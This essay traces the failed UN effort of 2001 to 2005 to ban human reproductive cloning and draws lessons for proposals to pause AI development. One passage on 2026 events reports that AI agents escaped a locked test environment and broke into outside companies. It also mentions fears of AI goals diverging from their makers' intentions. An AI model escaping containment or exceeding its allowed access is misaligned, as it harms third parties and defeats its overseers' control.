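# The failed treaty against human reproductive cloning and its lessons for AI moratoria

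## Cloning, treaties and AI moratoria: what the terms mean

Between 2001 and 2005, the member states of the United Nations tried to write a treaty against cloning human beings. No government that spoke in the talks defended making cloned children, but the talks produced only a non-binding declaration, on which the states split. Researchers, legislators and staff at AI companies now propose international agreements to halt or forbid some AI development, and some campaigners cite human cloning as a case in which the world held back. Why did near-unanimous opposition to making cloned children not lead to a treaty, and what does that show about AI?

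### How cloning works

A clone carries the same genes in its cell nuclei as another individual. Identical twins are natural clones. The technique at issue in the UN talks was somatic cell nuclear transfer. "Somatic" means that the genes come from an ordinary body cell rather than an egg or sperm. *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), a report by an expert panel of the US National Academies, describes the procedure.

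To clone an individual, laboratory staff remove the chromosomes from an unfertilised egg and replace them with the nucleus of a body cell from that individual. Because no sperm fertilises the egg, they use electric pulses or chemicals to make it start dividing, as the review *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* describes. Often the egg doesn't divide. If it does, it becomes a blastocyst, an early embryo of 64 to 200 cells, within four or five days.

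The steps up to this point are the same for either purpose. In reproductive cloning, a doctor then places the blastocyst in a uterus, where it may implant and grow into a child. In research cloning, which many sources call therapeutic cloning, scientists don't implant the blastocyst but take cells from it and grow them into a line of embryonic stem cells. These cells can turn into almost any tissue, and because they carry the patient's own nuclear genes, the patient's immune system should be less likely to reject a transplant grown from them. The National Academies panel saw clear therapeutic potential in research cloning but called it "nascent".

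Even a successful clone would not be a perfect copy. A little DNA sits outside the nucleus, in the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy, and a clone normally gets its mitochondria from the egg donor. The clone would also develop in a different womb and, if the original is an adult, grow up in a different generation.

Because reproductive and research cloning share their early steps, a legislator who wants to stop only cloned births has to forbid just the last step. The panel did this by defining reproductive cloning, for the purpose of a ban, as placing in a uterus a human blastocyst made by nuclear transfer. A treaty on that model is a narrow ban, which leaves each state to decide about research cloning. A comprehensive ban forbids creating cloned human embryos for any purpose, including stem cell research. People who give the embryo a moral status of its own have a reason to want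 a comprehensive ban even if no cloned child is ever born. There is also a practical argument for one, since a narrow ban lets lawful laboratories perfect and produce the embryos that a rogue clinic would need. The panel answered that a ban with criminal penalties on implantation would deal with any misuse, and that the medical dangers that justified forbidding cloned births did not apply to cells in a dish.

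### Dolly and the first international response

Dolly the sheep made cloning an urgent subject. Researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland created her using a cell from the mammary gland of a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe and an egg from a Scottish Blackface. A Blackface surrogate gave birth to her on 5 July 1996, and her white face was an early sign that she was not the surrogate's genetic daughter. The institute announced her on 22 February 1997 and took 3,000 telephone calls in the following week, according to the University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly*.

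Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Scientists in Cambridge had cloned a sheep from an embryo cell in 1984, and Roslin had produced two more from embryonic cells in 1995. As an embryo grows, its cells specialise into types such as skin, nerve and gland, and biologists had not known whether this permanently altered their genes. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, concluded from Dolly's birth that specialisation had not irreversibly altered the genes in her donor cell. To the public, her birth suggested more simply that an adult human might be cloned too.

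The method was very inefficient, taking 277 nuclear transfers to produce one viable lamb, according to Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing*. By the time of the National Academies' review, scientists had cloned five mammalian species from adult or fetal cells, but many clones died in the womb, some late in pregnancy, and newborns were often abnormal. The panel concluded that human reproductive cloning was "dangerous and likely to fail" and doubted that any responsible doctor would try it. It also noted that some groups had already announced plans to do so, and that private American fertility clinics, which federal regulators did not oversee, had much of the necessary technology.

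On 11 November 1997, less than nine months after the announcement, the General Conference of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, unanimously adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. Article 11 lists reproductive cloning as an example of practices contrary to human dignity that "shall not be permitted". The UN General Assembly endorsed the text in December 1998, and the United Nations (2005) recalled the wording of Article 11 at the start of its own declaration. Despite the word "shall", the Center for Genetics and Society's *UNESCO Declarations on Bioethics and Human Rights* classes the UNESCO document as non-binding, so states could ignore it without breaking a treaty. Article 11 names only reproductive cloning, so on cloning the 1997 vote covered only the point on which everyone already agreed.

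### How the United Nations makes a treaty

Turning such a principle into binding law takes several stages, and a proposal can fail at any of them. A state first asks the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, to put the subject on its agenda, as France and Germany did for reproductive cloning in 2001. Legal subjects go to the Assembly's Sixth Committee. Every member state may sit on this committee, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*.

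Next the states need a negotiating mandate, an agreed statement of what the treaty is to be about. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* shows how important this stage can be. In resolution 56/93 of 12 December 2001, the General Assembly set up a special committee, open to all members, to meet for a week from 25 February 2002. The committee was to hear a day of presentations by experts in genetics and bioethics, then consider a mandate, including a list of the existing international texts and a list of the legal issues that a convention should address. The Assembly had to adopt the mandate before it could recall the committee to negotiate the treaty.

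The Assembly never adopted a negotiating mandate, so formal negotiations did not begin, even though Costa Rica submitted a draft convention in 2003. A mandate sets a treaty's scope, and states spent four years disagreeing over whether the cloning treaty should cover only reproductive cloning or all cloning.

The Sixth Committee's custom of deciding by consensus made the dispute harder to settle. Consensus means that a text passes without a vote, even if some delegations dislike it. In the 2018 session, according to UN News' *General Assembly's Sixth Committee, handling the 'nuts and bolts' of international law* (2018), several delegations disliked the wording of certain drafts, yet the committee approved all 23 resolutions and 7 decisions without voting. Consensus is useful for treaties because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. If a majority outvotes the countries whose conduct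 matters most, it gets a treaty without them. But requiring consensus also lets a determined minority delay the work for a long time. The committee eventually departed from the custom on cloning, voting in 2003 and again in 2005.

Had the states agreed on a text, the remaining steps would have been these, as the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines them:

- Adoption settles the wording. For a treaty negotiated inside an international organisation, this usually happens through a resolution of a body such as the General Assembly.
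- Signature shows that a state means to continue. Where the treaty also requires ratification, a signatory is not yet bound by its terms, though it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.
- Ratification is the state's consent to be bound. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws.
- Entry into force usually comes when a fixed number of states have consented. Some treaties add that particular states must be among them.

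A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that it does not accept certain provisions, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

"Convention" is the usual title for a formal treaty open to many countries. States often choose "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations and taking on no obligations, as they did in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The title alone doesn't settle whether a document is binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty, and provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states did not originally intend to bind anyone, may have become binding later as customary law. The test for a treaty is whether the parties intended to be bound. In the cloning talks, their intention not to be bound was plain enough, because states turned to a declaration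 after they had failed to agree on a convention.

### Training, compute and the frontier

Proposals to restrain AI use a few technical terms. Developers train an AI model by having computers process very large amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in operations, used to train or run a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) noted that companies and regulators have used the phrase to separate the largest and potentially riskiest models from the rest. Superintelligence is roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though its exact definition varies between proposals.

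Treaty drafters care about compute because large amounts of it require chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders might be able to find and count. Cloning by nuclear transfer, by contrast, needs little more than a well-equipped fertility laboratory.

### Pause, moratorium, prohibition

People use these words loosely, often for the same proposal. A useful test is to ask what happens if nobody does anything further.

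A fixed-term pause lets work resume when the time runs out. The US President's Council on Bioethics proposed one in July 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*, the council's members unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning but divided 10 to 7 in favour of a four-year moratorium on cloning for medical research. A time limit can attract people who would refuse a permanent ban, since it commits them to very little, and it gives opponents of the research a few years to argue for further restrictions.

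A conditional moratorium lasts until its conditions are met. One example is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders drafted in March 2026. It would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that provided for federal review of AI products before release, gave workers a share in the economic gains, and limited the centres' effects on electricity bills, the environment and local communities. Even then, construction could not restart unless one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium. If Congress did nothing, the halt would continue indefinitely, so a moratorium whose conditions are hard enough to meet can become a prohibition in effect.

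A permanent prohibition lasts until lawmakers repeal or amend it. The National Academies panel recommended something close to this for reproductive cloning. It wanted a legally enforceable ban because it thought substantial penalties would deter rogue cloners better than a moratorium or a voluntary system. But it also recommended a scientific review within five years, and advised lawmakers to reconsider the ban only if new evidence showed the procedure was likely to be safe and effective and a broad national dialogue favoured reopening the matter. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions for lifting the prohibition it calls for, scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

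### The 2023 letter

The best-known call for an AI pause was for a fixed term. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risk, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to spend the time on shared safety protocols, while other AI research could continue.

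The drafters did not define a measure for "more powerful than GPT-4" or, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time, explain how anyone would verify the pause. Any treaty would have to do both. As a precedent, they wrote that society had "hit pause" on dangerous technologies before, and a footnote listed human cloning as the first example, ahead of human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. The cloning example is awkward in one respect, because human cloning has been held back without a worldwide treaty.

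More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by September 2023, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the pause did not happen. Six months on, Axios found that the work was "still charging ahead", though it credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the organisers, the Future of Life Institute, pointed to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and a coming summit in Britain. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, noted that no new laws had passed. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter virtue signalling that had lost its authors the trust of the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what the models could do.

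Three years later, calls for a pause were coming from inside the AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became the first frontier laboratory to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. The incident led OpenAI to pause its own model training. That month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework able to slow development. Fortune (2026) described the central fear as a combination of two risks: AI systems may take over the design of their own successors, and their goals may diverge from their makers' intentions in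 ways that become visible only once the systems have more autonomy.

The signatories of 2026 did not ask any company to stop alone, and wrote that competitive pressure made that impossible. Axios compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory model in which everyone gains if all hold back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. American companies and officials fear above all that a US halt would give China the lead.

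## 2001 to 2002: France and Germany propose a narrow treaty

### A request confined to cloned births

On 7 August 2001 the French and German missions to the United Nations wrote to the Secretary-General, asking that the General Assembly take up a treaty against the reproductive cloning of human beings at its next session. The session would open the following month, according to UN News' *General Assembly committee to discuss proposed ban on human cloning* (2001). They made the request because researchers at certain laboratories had announced plans to clone a person soon.

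France and Germany had already banned research cloning at home, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*. They left it out of their proposal because they expected a treaty to succeed only without it, not because they wanted to protect it. They also hoped that a first treaty would give states a precedent and a structure for harder questions in human genetics. Some recent evidence supported their caution. In the United Nations debate of February 2002, a European Commission official said that a European Parliament report on human genetics had failed after a year of work because it covered too many topics at once.

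UNESCO was the obvious alternative forum, since its 1997 declaration already contained the principle that human reproductive cloning should not be permitted. But the declaration was not binding, and UNESCO's new initiative covered universal norms for all of bioethics, which would have put cloning back among the disputed subjects. According to the United Nations' *Committee Charged with Elaborating Convention to Ban Human Cloning Concludes First Session*, France and Germany thought the Sixth Committee better suited to a negotiation full of legal and technical problems. Christian Much, the German delegate, presented the treaty as a way to make UNESCO's agreed principle binding. The sponsors kept UNESCO and the World Health Organization involved as observers.

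Forty-eight other states joined them as co-sponsors, and on 12 December 2001 the General Assembly adopted resolution 56/93 without a vote.

### Starting before agreeing on the subject

The sponsors moved this fast partly because they asked for little. The French delegate introduced the draft resolution on 19 November and called it purely procedural, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. It set up a committee to discuss a mandate, so governments could support it without having a view on research cloning, and most had not yet stated one. Spain, Costa Rica, Italy and Honduras were among the draft's original sponsors (United Nations, 2001), but within a year all four were sponsoring a rival text.

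Some delegations already had reservations in November. The observer for the Holy See, which speaks for the Vatican at the UN, told the committee that it had to address research cloning as well. Israel's delegate wanted a detailed study of the subject before anyone discussed what form a treaty should take. Grenada's delegate came closest to dissent by proposing a convention "on" reproductive cloning rather than "against" it, so that the committee could fairly hear the argument that prohibition would drive research underground. He withdrew the proposal, and the following year Grenada sponsored the comprehensive ban.

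The special committee met on 25 February 2002 and spent its first day hearing five experts: the American bioethicist Arthur Caplan, a Spanish professor of pharmacy, a Chilean specialist in reproductive medicine, an Israeli specialist in health rights and ethics, and a Filipino philosopher. Caplan told the delegates that the ethical issues remained obscure and misunderstood, largely because people knew cloning from science fiction and the popular media. Mantell (2002) reported that Syrian and Iraqi diplomats asked why the panel included no Arab or Islamic experts. A UN official replied that the experts did not represent nations and that UNESCO and the World Health Organization had recommended them. The complaint mattered more than it may have seemed at the time, because the Islamic states later held the deciding votes.

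The briefing didn't help the sponsors keep the subject narrow. The next day, Uganda's delegate said she was disturbed to learn that stem cell research in effect killed the embryos, and she asked for a broad convention. Several other delegates called their views preliminary because their governments were still forming a position. According to the United Nations' *Draft report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2002), some argued that resolution 56/93 had not fixed the treaty's scope, even though the resolution's title mentioned only reproductive cloning. Wurst (2002), in *Cloning*, reported that Much himself called the choice between a total and a partial ban "the real fundamental issue". The week ended without a conclusion.

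### Spain's argument from implied permission

Spain set out its case in a memorandum for the working group that took over the talks in September 2002. The group's report, the United Nations' *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2002), reproduces it in full. Besides arguing that nobody could enforce a partial ban, Spain argued that banning one form of cloning would imply that the other was permitted. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

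1. Reproductive and research cloning violate the same thing, human dignity, so a law that forbids one has no sound basis for leaving out the other.
2. If a treaty on cloning forbids only one form, people may read the omission as tacit acceptance of the other.
3. In the countries that join, this reading will strengthen the movement to authorise research cloning expressly.
4. A narrow treaty would therefore not be neutral about research cloning. It would help to spread it, with the apparent approval of the United Nations.

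The sponsors didn't need to dispute the first premise. Norway's government also opposed research cloning, and it still backed the narrow treaty.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. No worldwide treaty forbade research cloning, so states could already allow it, and a narrow treaty would not have changed that. Jonathan Huston, the delegate of Liechtenstein, compared the situation to abortion. No international convention forbids abortion, he said, but nobody concludes that states have thereby authorised it, and Liechtenstein itself treated it as a crime in all but narrow circumstances.

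The third premise is a prediction, and Norway counts against it too. Norway's delegate told the United Nations Sixth Committee on 17 October 2002 that Norwegian law already banned reproductive cloning and that the government had since presented a bill to ban research cloning as well. One country is not much evidence, but Spain's memorandum gave no example of a narrow ban that had led to legalisation.

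France and Germany responded to Spain by adding a disclaimer to their September text. The drafters of the convention were to specify that banning reproductive cloning "does not imply the authorization of other forms" of cloning. Delegates then debated the word "authorization". One suggested "legalization" instead. China, which wanted embryonic stem cell research encouraged under strict supervision, proposed "endorsement", and the sponsors used that word in October.

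This adequately answered the legal point, because nobody could plausibly say that states had tacitly accepted research cloning in a treaty that expressly declined to endorse it. The new noun weakened the clause slightly, since a government can permit a practice without endorsing it.

But the disclaimer addressed only a possible misreading of the treaty. The main objection was that under a narrow treaty, whatever its wording, laboratories in some countries would go on creating and destroying cloned embryos. Spain's delegate had also warned in February that a narrow treaty would waste a historic opportunity. He had a point about bargaining, because revulsion at cloned babies was the best available means of winning support for a ban on research cloning, and that pressure would be gone once a treaty had banned reproductive cloning.

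### The promise of a second treaty

The sponsors tried to make up for this with what they called a step-by-step approach. The Assembly would promise to "favourably consider" any proposal for talks on other forms of cloning as soon as the first negotiation ended. Meanwhile, the World Health Organization and UNESCO would prepare a background paper for those talks by the end of 2003.

This was a poor exchange for Spain and its allies, because a promise to consider something favourably commits nobody to the outcome. The sponsors had also undermined the offer with their main argument, that no consensus existed on research cloning and that any attempt to include it would sink the treaty. If that was true in 2002, a separate negotiation on research cloning would presumably have been even harder, because it would not have included the popular ban on reproductive cloning.

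The same offer worried states that wanted research cloning to continue, because it committed them to a process that might end in a ban on it. Britain proposed amendments to almost every part of the offer. Under its amendments, a second treaty would be only a "possibility". The Assembly would consider proposals "carefully", not "favourably", and look for the most appropriate international approach, which might not be a treaty. The background paper would inform that discussion instead of preparing a negotiation. The October version moved a good way towards the British position. Under that version, the Assembly would consider proposals "as a priority", with no indication of what it would decide. Each change that reduced the risk for Britain also made the offer less valuable to Spain. Despite the changes, Britain, which had sponsored the 2001 resolution, did not sponsor the October draft.

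The offer did keep the support of some states that disliked research cloning but cared more about stopping cloned births. Norway and the OIC both agreed to address reproductive cloning first. Speaking for the OIC in October, Sudan's delegate said the committee should urgently prepare its draft and then continue negotiating on research cloning.

Delegates also suggested a two-tier convention that would require all parties to ban reproductive cloning and let each choose whether to accept further provisions on research cloning. Spain, France and Germany could then have bound one another on research cloning without requiring Britain or China to follow. Neither of the drafts submitted in October included this option. It would have been hard to reconcile with Spain's first premise, because it made the ban on what Spain considered an offence against human dignity optional.

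### Mexico's interim moratorium

In September, Mexico proposed an Assembly declaration that, until states adopted a convention, they "shall not permit any research, experiment, development or application" of any technique aimed at cloning human beings.

The wording of this holding measure was not limited to reproductive cloning, so anyone who counted a cloned embryo as a human being would read it as a comprehensive ban with immediate effect. It also had no end date. Governments that allowed research cloning would have given up at the outset what they were negotiating to keep, and could have regained it only through a treaty that their opponents had little reason to hurry. This helps explain why few of those governments supported the idea.

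The moratorium could soon no longer be considered neutral. The Holy See combined Mexico's wording with a statement that all human cloning is in essence reproductive, and Spain and the United States then copied the declaration almost word for word into their own draft. Mexico also proposed a softer formula, which applied only to forms of cloning "contrary to human dignity", and France and Germany added it to their draft. But each government could decide whether that included research cloning, so the formula would have stopped very little.

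### A race against time

France and Germany argued throughout that a treaty was urgent. In a memorandum to other governments they described "a race against time" against irresponsible researchers, some of whom said they had already tried to implant cloned embryos. Much told the Sixth Committee in October 2002 that two doctors had credibly announced that the first cloned baby would be born within a year or two. Few countries had laws against reproductive cloning, and a scientist who met a ban in one country could move to another. A worldwide norm would prevent this and might also deter private funders. Much said these funders would learn that they were heading for "a solid reputation as an enemy of humanity" and not for a Nobel Prize.

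The sponsors inferred that states should first ban what everyone already wanted to ban. But they hoped for a draft convention by the end of 2003, and states would still have had to adopt, sign and ratify it after that. If the doctors' forecast was right, a cloned baby would probably have been born before the treaty took effect. France and Germany saw this difficulty, since they also asked governments to pass national bans without waiting for the treaty. No one has confirmed that the forecast came true.

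Spain and the United States also asked for a text "as a matter of urgency", but with a wider scope, so urgency was not a reason to choose one camp's proposal over the other's. By insisting that the treaty could not wait, France and Germany weakened their bargaining position against governments that preferred no treaty to a narrow one.

### Rival drafts and a postponement

Germany and Spain introduced competing resolutions on 17 October 2002. Both texts and their sponsors are in the Sixth Committee's report, a United Nations document from November 2002 that has the same title as the working group's report.

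| | Narrow draft | Comprehensive draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 22, including Germany, France, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan and Norway | 37, including Spain, the United States, Italy, Costa Rica, the Philippines and Nigeria |
| The convention would forbid | Reproductive cloning | All cloning that creates a human embryo |
| Timetable | Draft by the end of 2003 if possible | Talks from 24 March 2003, with no date for finishing |
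| Cloning for research | Each state decides; the Assembly considers further proposals later | Forbidden for human embryos; still allowed for DNA, tissues, organs, plants and animals |
| Until there is a convention | States ban reproductive cloning, and halt or ban other forms contrary to human dignity | States permit no human cloning of any kind |

Much attacked the comprehensive draft as an "all-or-nothing approach" that mixed agreed and disputed questions and so helped only rogue researchers, fraudulent doctors and "obscure religious sects". Huston added that many countries would find it impossible to sign such a broad treaty. The American delegate, Sichan Siv, replied that everyone might agree that reproductive cloning was wrong, but not everyone agreed that banning it alone was acceptable or would work. The French and German plan was flawed because it assumed that countries opposed to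 reproductive cloning would also support a treaty that banned nothing else.

France and Germany had also misjudged the opposition. C-Fam, which opposed their proposal and campaigned for a total ban, reported in *UN to Reach Final Decision on Human Cloning/Vote Expected Tomorrow* that the two countries portrayed it as "consensus minus one", with only the United States outside. The Center for Genetics and Society, which was not campaigning on C-Fam's side, also reported that the sponsors had hoped the United States would voice its objections without blocking the treaty. Instead, the United States lobbied other delegations against it, and by the autumn about 40 countries wanted the ban to cover research cloning too.

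That was enough to prevent consensus, though far from a majority of the UN's 191 members. Neither side asked for a vote. On 6 November the Sixth Committee's chairman proposed a postponement, and the next day the committee agreed by consensus, without acting on either draft. A working group would meet again from 29 September to 3 October 2003.

This was probably the narrow ban's best chance, and its supporters missed it by not forcing a vote. The positions states took in October suggest that the sponsors might have won. The OIC had accepted their order of work, many governments were still undecided, and the comprehensive side had not yet reached full strength. It is less clear how much the sponsors would have gained, because a vote would have produced only a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the United States, with its private fertility clinics, could have declined to join. The sponsors had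 also based their case on consensus, and a contested vote would have shown that they lacked it. Even so, a mandate with some opponents would have given them more than the postponement did.

Campaigners for an AI moratorium also argue from urgency, and they may be tempted to seek a narrow agreement first and a wider one later, as France and Germany did. The cloning talks suggest that urgency will not settle what to forbid, and that it strengthens the position of whoever minds delay least. If a first treaty covered only, say, the largest training runs, people who want a wider halt could object, as Spain did, that it would seem to approve everything below the limit and would use up public alarm that might have won support for a wider treaty. A promise of wider talks later might not win those people over, and it would give governments that mean to keep building AI a reason to resist the first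 step. In 2002 the sponsors would probably have done better to settle the scope early, by a vote if necessary, while many governments had no fixed position. This would work less well for AI, because outvoting the few countries that train frontier models would not bind them.

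## November 2003: one vote stops the comprehensive treaty

The two sides were no closer after the year's postponement. The working group met again in the autumn of 2003 and ended with the same recommendations as the year before, so the Sixth Committee again had rival draft resolutions to consider. The drafts were proposed instructions to the special committee on what kind of convention to write, not treaties themselves.

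### The Costa Rican and Belgian drafts

Costa Rica now led the comprehensive side. It introduced its draft on 20 October with 56 sponsors, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 10th meeting* (2005), and ten more states had joined by the day of the vote. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the United States had co-written the text. The convention would have banned all cloning of human embryos, and Costa Rica had already circulated a full version, including criminal provisions. The Holy See, which as an observer could speak but not vote, argued for the same ban.

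Belgium's draft had 14 sponsors at first, including Britain, China, Japan, Brazil and Sweden, and 23 states eventually supported it. It would have banned reproductive cloning outright and required states to control other forms of cloning "by adopting a ban or imposing a moratorium or regulating them", as quoted in UN News' *UN legal committee chairman looks to solve battling views on cloning*.

The Belgian draft went further than the 2002 proposal from France and Germany, which left research cloning to a possible second treaty. A country with no law on research cloning would have needed one. But the draft also strengthened Spain's old objection about implied permission. In 2002 the sponsors could answer that a treaty that did not cover research cloning did not endorse it. The Belgian draft listed regulated research as an acceptable way to comply. When Belgium reintroduced the text in 2004,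 its delegate told the United Nations that it neither recommended research cloning nor tried to justify it. Even so, a government could have licensed the research while complying with the treaty, which was much of what Spain had feared.

The United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2003) reports a different complaint from Italy's delegate, who said that every state already opposed reproductive cloning, so a treaty against it would only "restate the obvious". The best reply at the meeting came from Honduras, a state on his side, which cited a UNESCO count of 54 countries with specific legislation on cloning. The UN had 191 members, so well over half of them had agreed that reproductive cloning was wrong without passing any specific law against it.

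### France and Germany step back

France and Germany, which had started the process, sponsored neither draft, although Belgium had built its text on their ideas and China's delegate still referred to their working paper as the basis for a ban. Speaking for both governments on 21 October, Christian Much argued for a single convention that would deal with all forms of cloning and that everyone could accept. He said the two governments had already modified their initiative twice to accommodate other delegations.

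Domestic law made France and Germany's old position awkward to defend. Both countries already banned research cloning, and the French parliament was now considering a bill to prohibit cloning for any purpose. C-Fam, the group campaigning for a total ban, took credit for exposing the inconsistency in Germany's position and wrote that a severe reaction at home had made France take its name off its own proposal. C-Fam's account is partisan, and it is at best incomplete because France joined the sponsors of the Belgian text in 2004.

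Support for the narrow treaty also weakened among other members of the 2002 coalition. Norway, the best example of a country that opposed research cloning but still wanted a narrow treaty, joined the sponsors of Costa Rica's draft. Canada, another sponsor of the narrow draft in 2002, abstained. Australia preferred the Belgian text because it feared that trying to ban all human cloning at once would delay a ban on cloned births, but it did not vote with Belgium on the deciding motion.

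Much also told the committee that most states had sided with France and Germany the year before, but that the two governments had chosen not to force a decision. If he was right, the postponement had greatly weakened their position, since a year later they could no longer count on winning. He still held that "consensus later" was better than "vote now", an argument that suited a side expecting to lose, although he had also made it when he expected to win.

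Willson, the American delegate, rejected the appeal to custom. She said the committee had adopted 43 draft resolutions by vote during her time on it. She conceded that the Costa Rican side did not have consensus, but said it had a significant majority, and she saw no reason why that majority should not start work on a treaty.

### Iran's motion

The committee's chairman, Lauro Baja of the Philippines, had invited five states from each side to look for common ground. On 6 November he reported that they had failed to agree. Iran's delegate, speaking for the OIC, then moved to adjourn the debate until the Assembly's sixtieth session, which would open in September 2005.

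This was a no-action motion. Under rule 116 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, the chairman hears two speakers in favour and two against, then immediately calls a vote. If the motion passes, nobody votes on the drafts.

The OIC's reasons were partly religious, but its delegate argued in neutral terms that states needed time to study a complex subject and that the motion did not prejudge anyone's position on either draft. Belgium and India spoke in favour, arguing that a treaty meant for the whole world needed general agreement. India added that the treaty would work only if governments cooperated. Uganda, itself an OIC member, spoke against the motion and called it "merely a recognition of defeat".

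According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 23rd meeting* (2003), the Spanish delegate argued that the rules allowed a delegate to move to adjourn a debate, but not to adjourn it in part, to a chosen later session. She considered the motion a draft decision to take cloning off that year's agenda, which could not pass as a procedural motion. The chairman put the motion to a vote anyway.

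The motion carried by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Another 17 states were absent, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003).

| Vote | States | Who they included |
|---|---|---|
| For adjourning | 80 | All 14 original sponsors of the Belgian draft, about 30 OIC members, France, Germany, India, Mexico and Russia |
| Against | 79 | 62 of Costa Rica's 66 sponsors, and Australia, Austria, Israel and Poland |
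| Abstaining | 15 | Canada, Romania, Bangladesh and Colombia |
| Absent | 17 | Benin, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire and Turkmenistan, all sponsors of the Costa Rican draft |

The majority had no common view of cloning. Belgium's allies wanted to protect research. Mexico condemned any human cloning contrary to human dignity, but its delegate thought negotiating a convention without real agreement on the mandate was "doomed to failure". France and Germany said they wanted the widest possible ban, and called postponement "the lesser evil" because a vote on the drafts would divide the world over a basic question of bioethics. All of these governments could support delay without saying anything about embryos. The European Union's 15 members split ten to five, with Austria, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain against the motion.

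Nigeria's delegate said the committee had postponed the subject for one year in 2002 and had now postponed it for two years, so perhaps in 2005 it would postpone it for four.

### If one more state had voted no

A tied vote in a committee of the General Assembly counts as a rejection, so one more vote against the motion would have made the count 80 to 80 and defeated it. The committee would then have gone on to the drafts. Four sponsors of Costa Rica's draft did not vote, so the comprehensive side may seem to have lost because one friendly delegate was absent.

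That may be too simple, because Benin, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire and Turkmenistan also belonged to the OIC, which had announced that its decision to table the motion was unanimous. Voting against the motion would have meant publicly opposing their own group. About a dozen OIC members did so, including Uganda and Nigeria, but a government caught between its co-sponsors and its bloc might well have preferred to be absent. Nothing in the record shows whether these four stayed away by accident.

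The Costa Rican draft might have passed if the committee had voted on it. If all 79 opponents of delay except Australia had supported it, the four missing sponsors had turned up and done the same, and all 80 supporters of delay had joined Australia in voting against it, it would have passed by 82 to 81. This calculation probably underestimates support for the draft, since the OIC states had not committed themselves against a comprehensive ban and some would presumably have abstained or voted for one. It also leaves out the 15 abstainers, who could have tipped so close a vote either way. After the vote, US diplomats said they had made major progress in building support for a ban (RFE/RL, 2003), but that does not show they had a majority. The best evidence that the draft could have passed is that the United States lobbied hard for a vote on it and Belgium asked the committee not to hold one.

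The single vote probably stopped a mandate to negotiate a comprehensive treaty, but it is much less certain that it stopped the treaty itself. States would still have had to negotiate, adopt and ratify the treaty, and several of the governments it was meant to restrain had no intention of taking part.

### From two years to one

The committee's decision was only a recommendation to the full General Assembly, where the same states had votes. Costa Rica tried again there with a new draft resolution, which would have recalled the special committee for a week in 2004 to write a convention "as a matter of urgency". The draft would also have dropped "reproductive" from the agenda item's title and declared that states should prohibit all human cloning in the meantime, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda* describes.

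Supporters of the total ban planned to force a second vote, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN to revisit cloning in one year*, but delegates reached an agreement on the morning of 9 December, before the session opened. The Assembly took no action on the two-year delay or Costa Rica's draft, and instead put the item on the 2004 agenda without a vote.

Both sides had reasons to accept the compromise. The supporters of delay had won by only one vote, and a few absent delegations could have reversed that result in a new ballot. Costa Rica's side could not be sure of winning either, and the compromise let it return to the subject a year sooner, though it gave up the rest of its text. The agenda item kept "reproductive" in its title, and the Assembly scheduled no meeting of the special committee.

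Egypt went along with the agreement, but its delegate objected to the precedent of the full Assembly reopening a matter its legal committee had already decided. If that became normal, the side that lost a committee vote could always demand another in the full Assembly.

### States with laboratories and states without

The sponsors of Costa Rica's proposal included Italy, Spain and the United States, but most were small or poor countries, such as Nauru, Tuvalu, Haiti and Burundi, with no cloning research to give up. Its opponents included Britain, China, Japan and Sweden, whose scientists either worked in the field or could readily enter it. But many OIC states that voted for delay had no cloning laboratories either, and Norway and Australia, which had advanced medical research, voted against delay.

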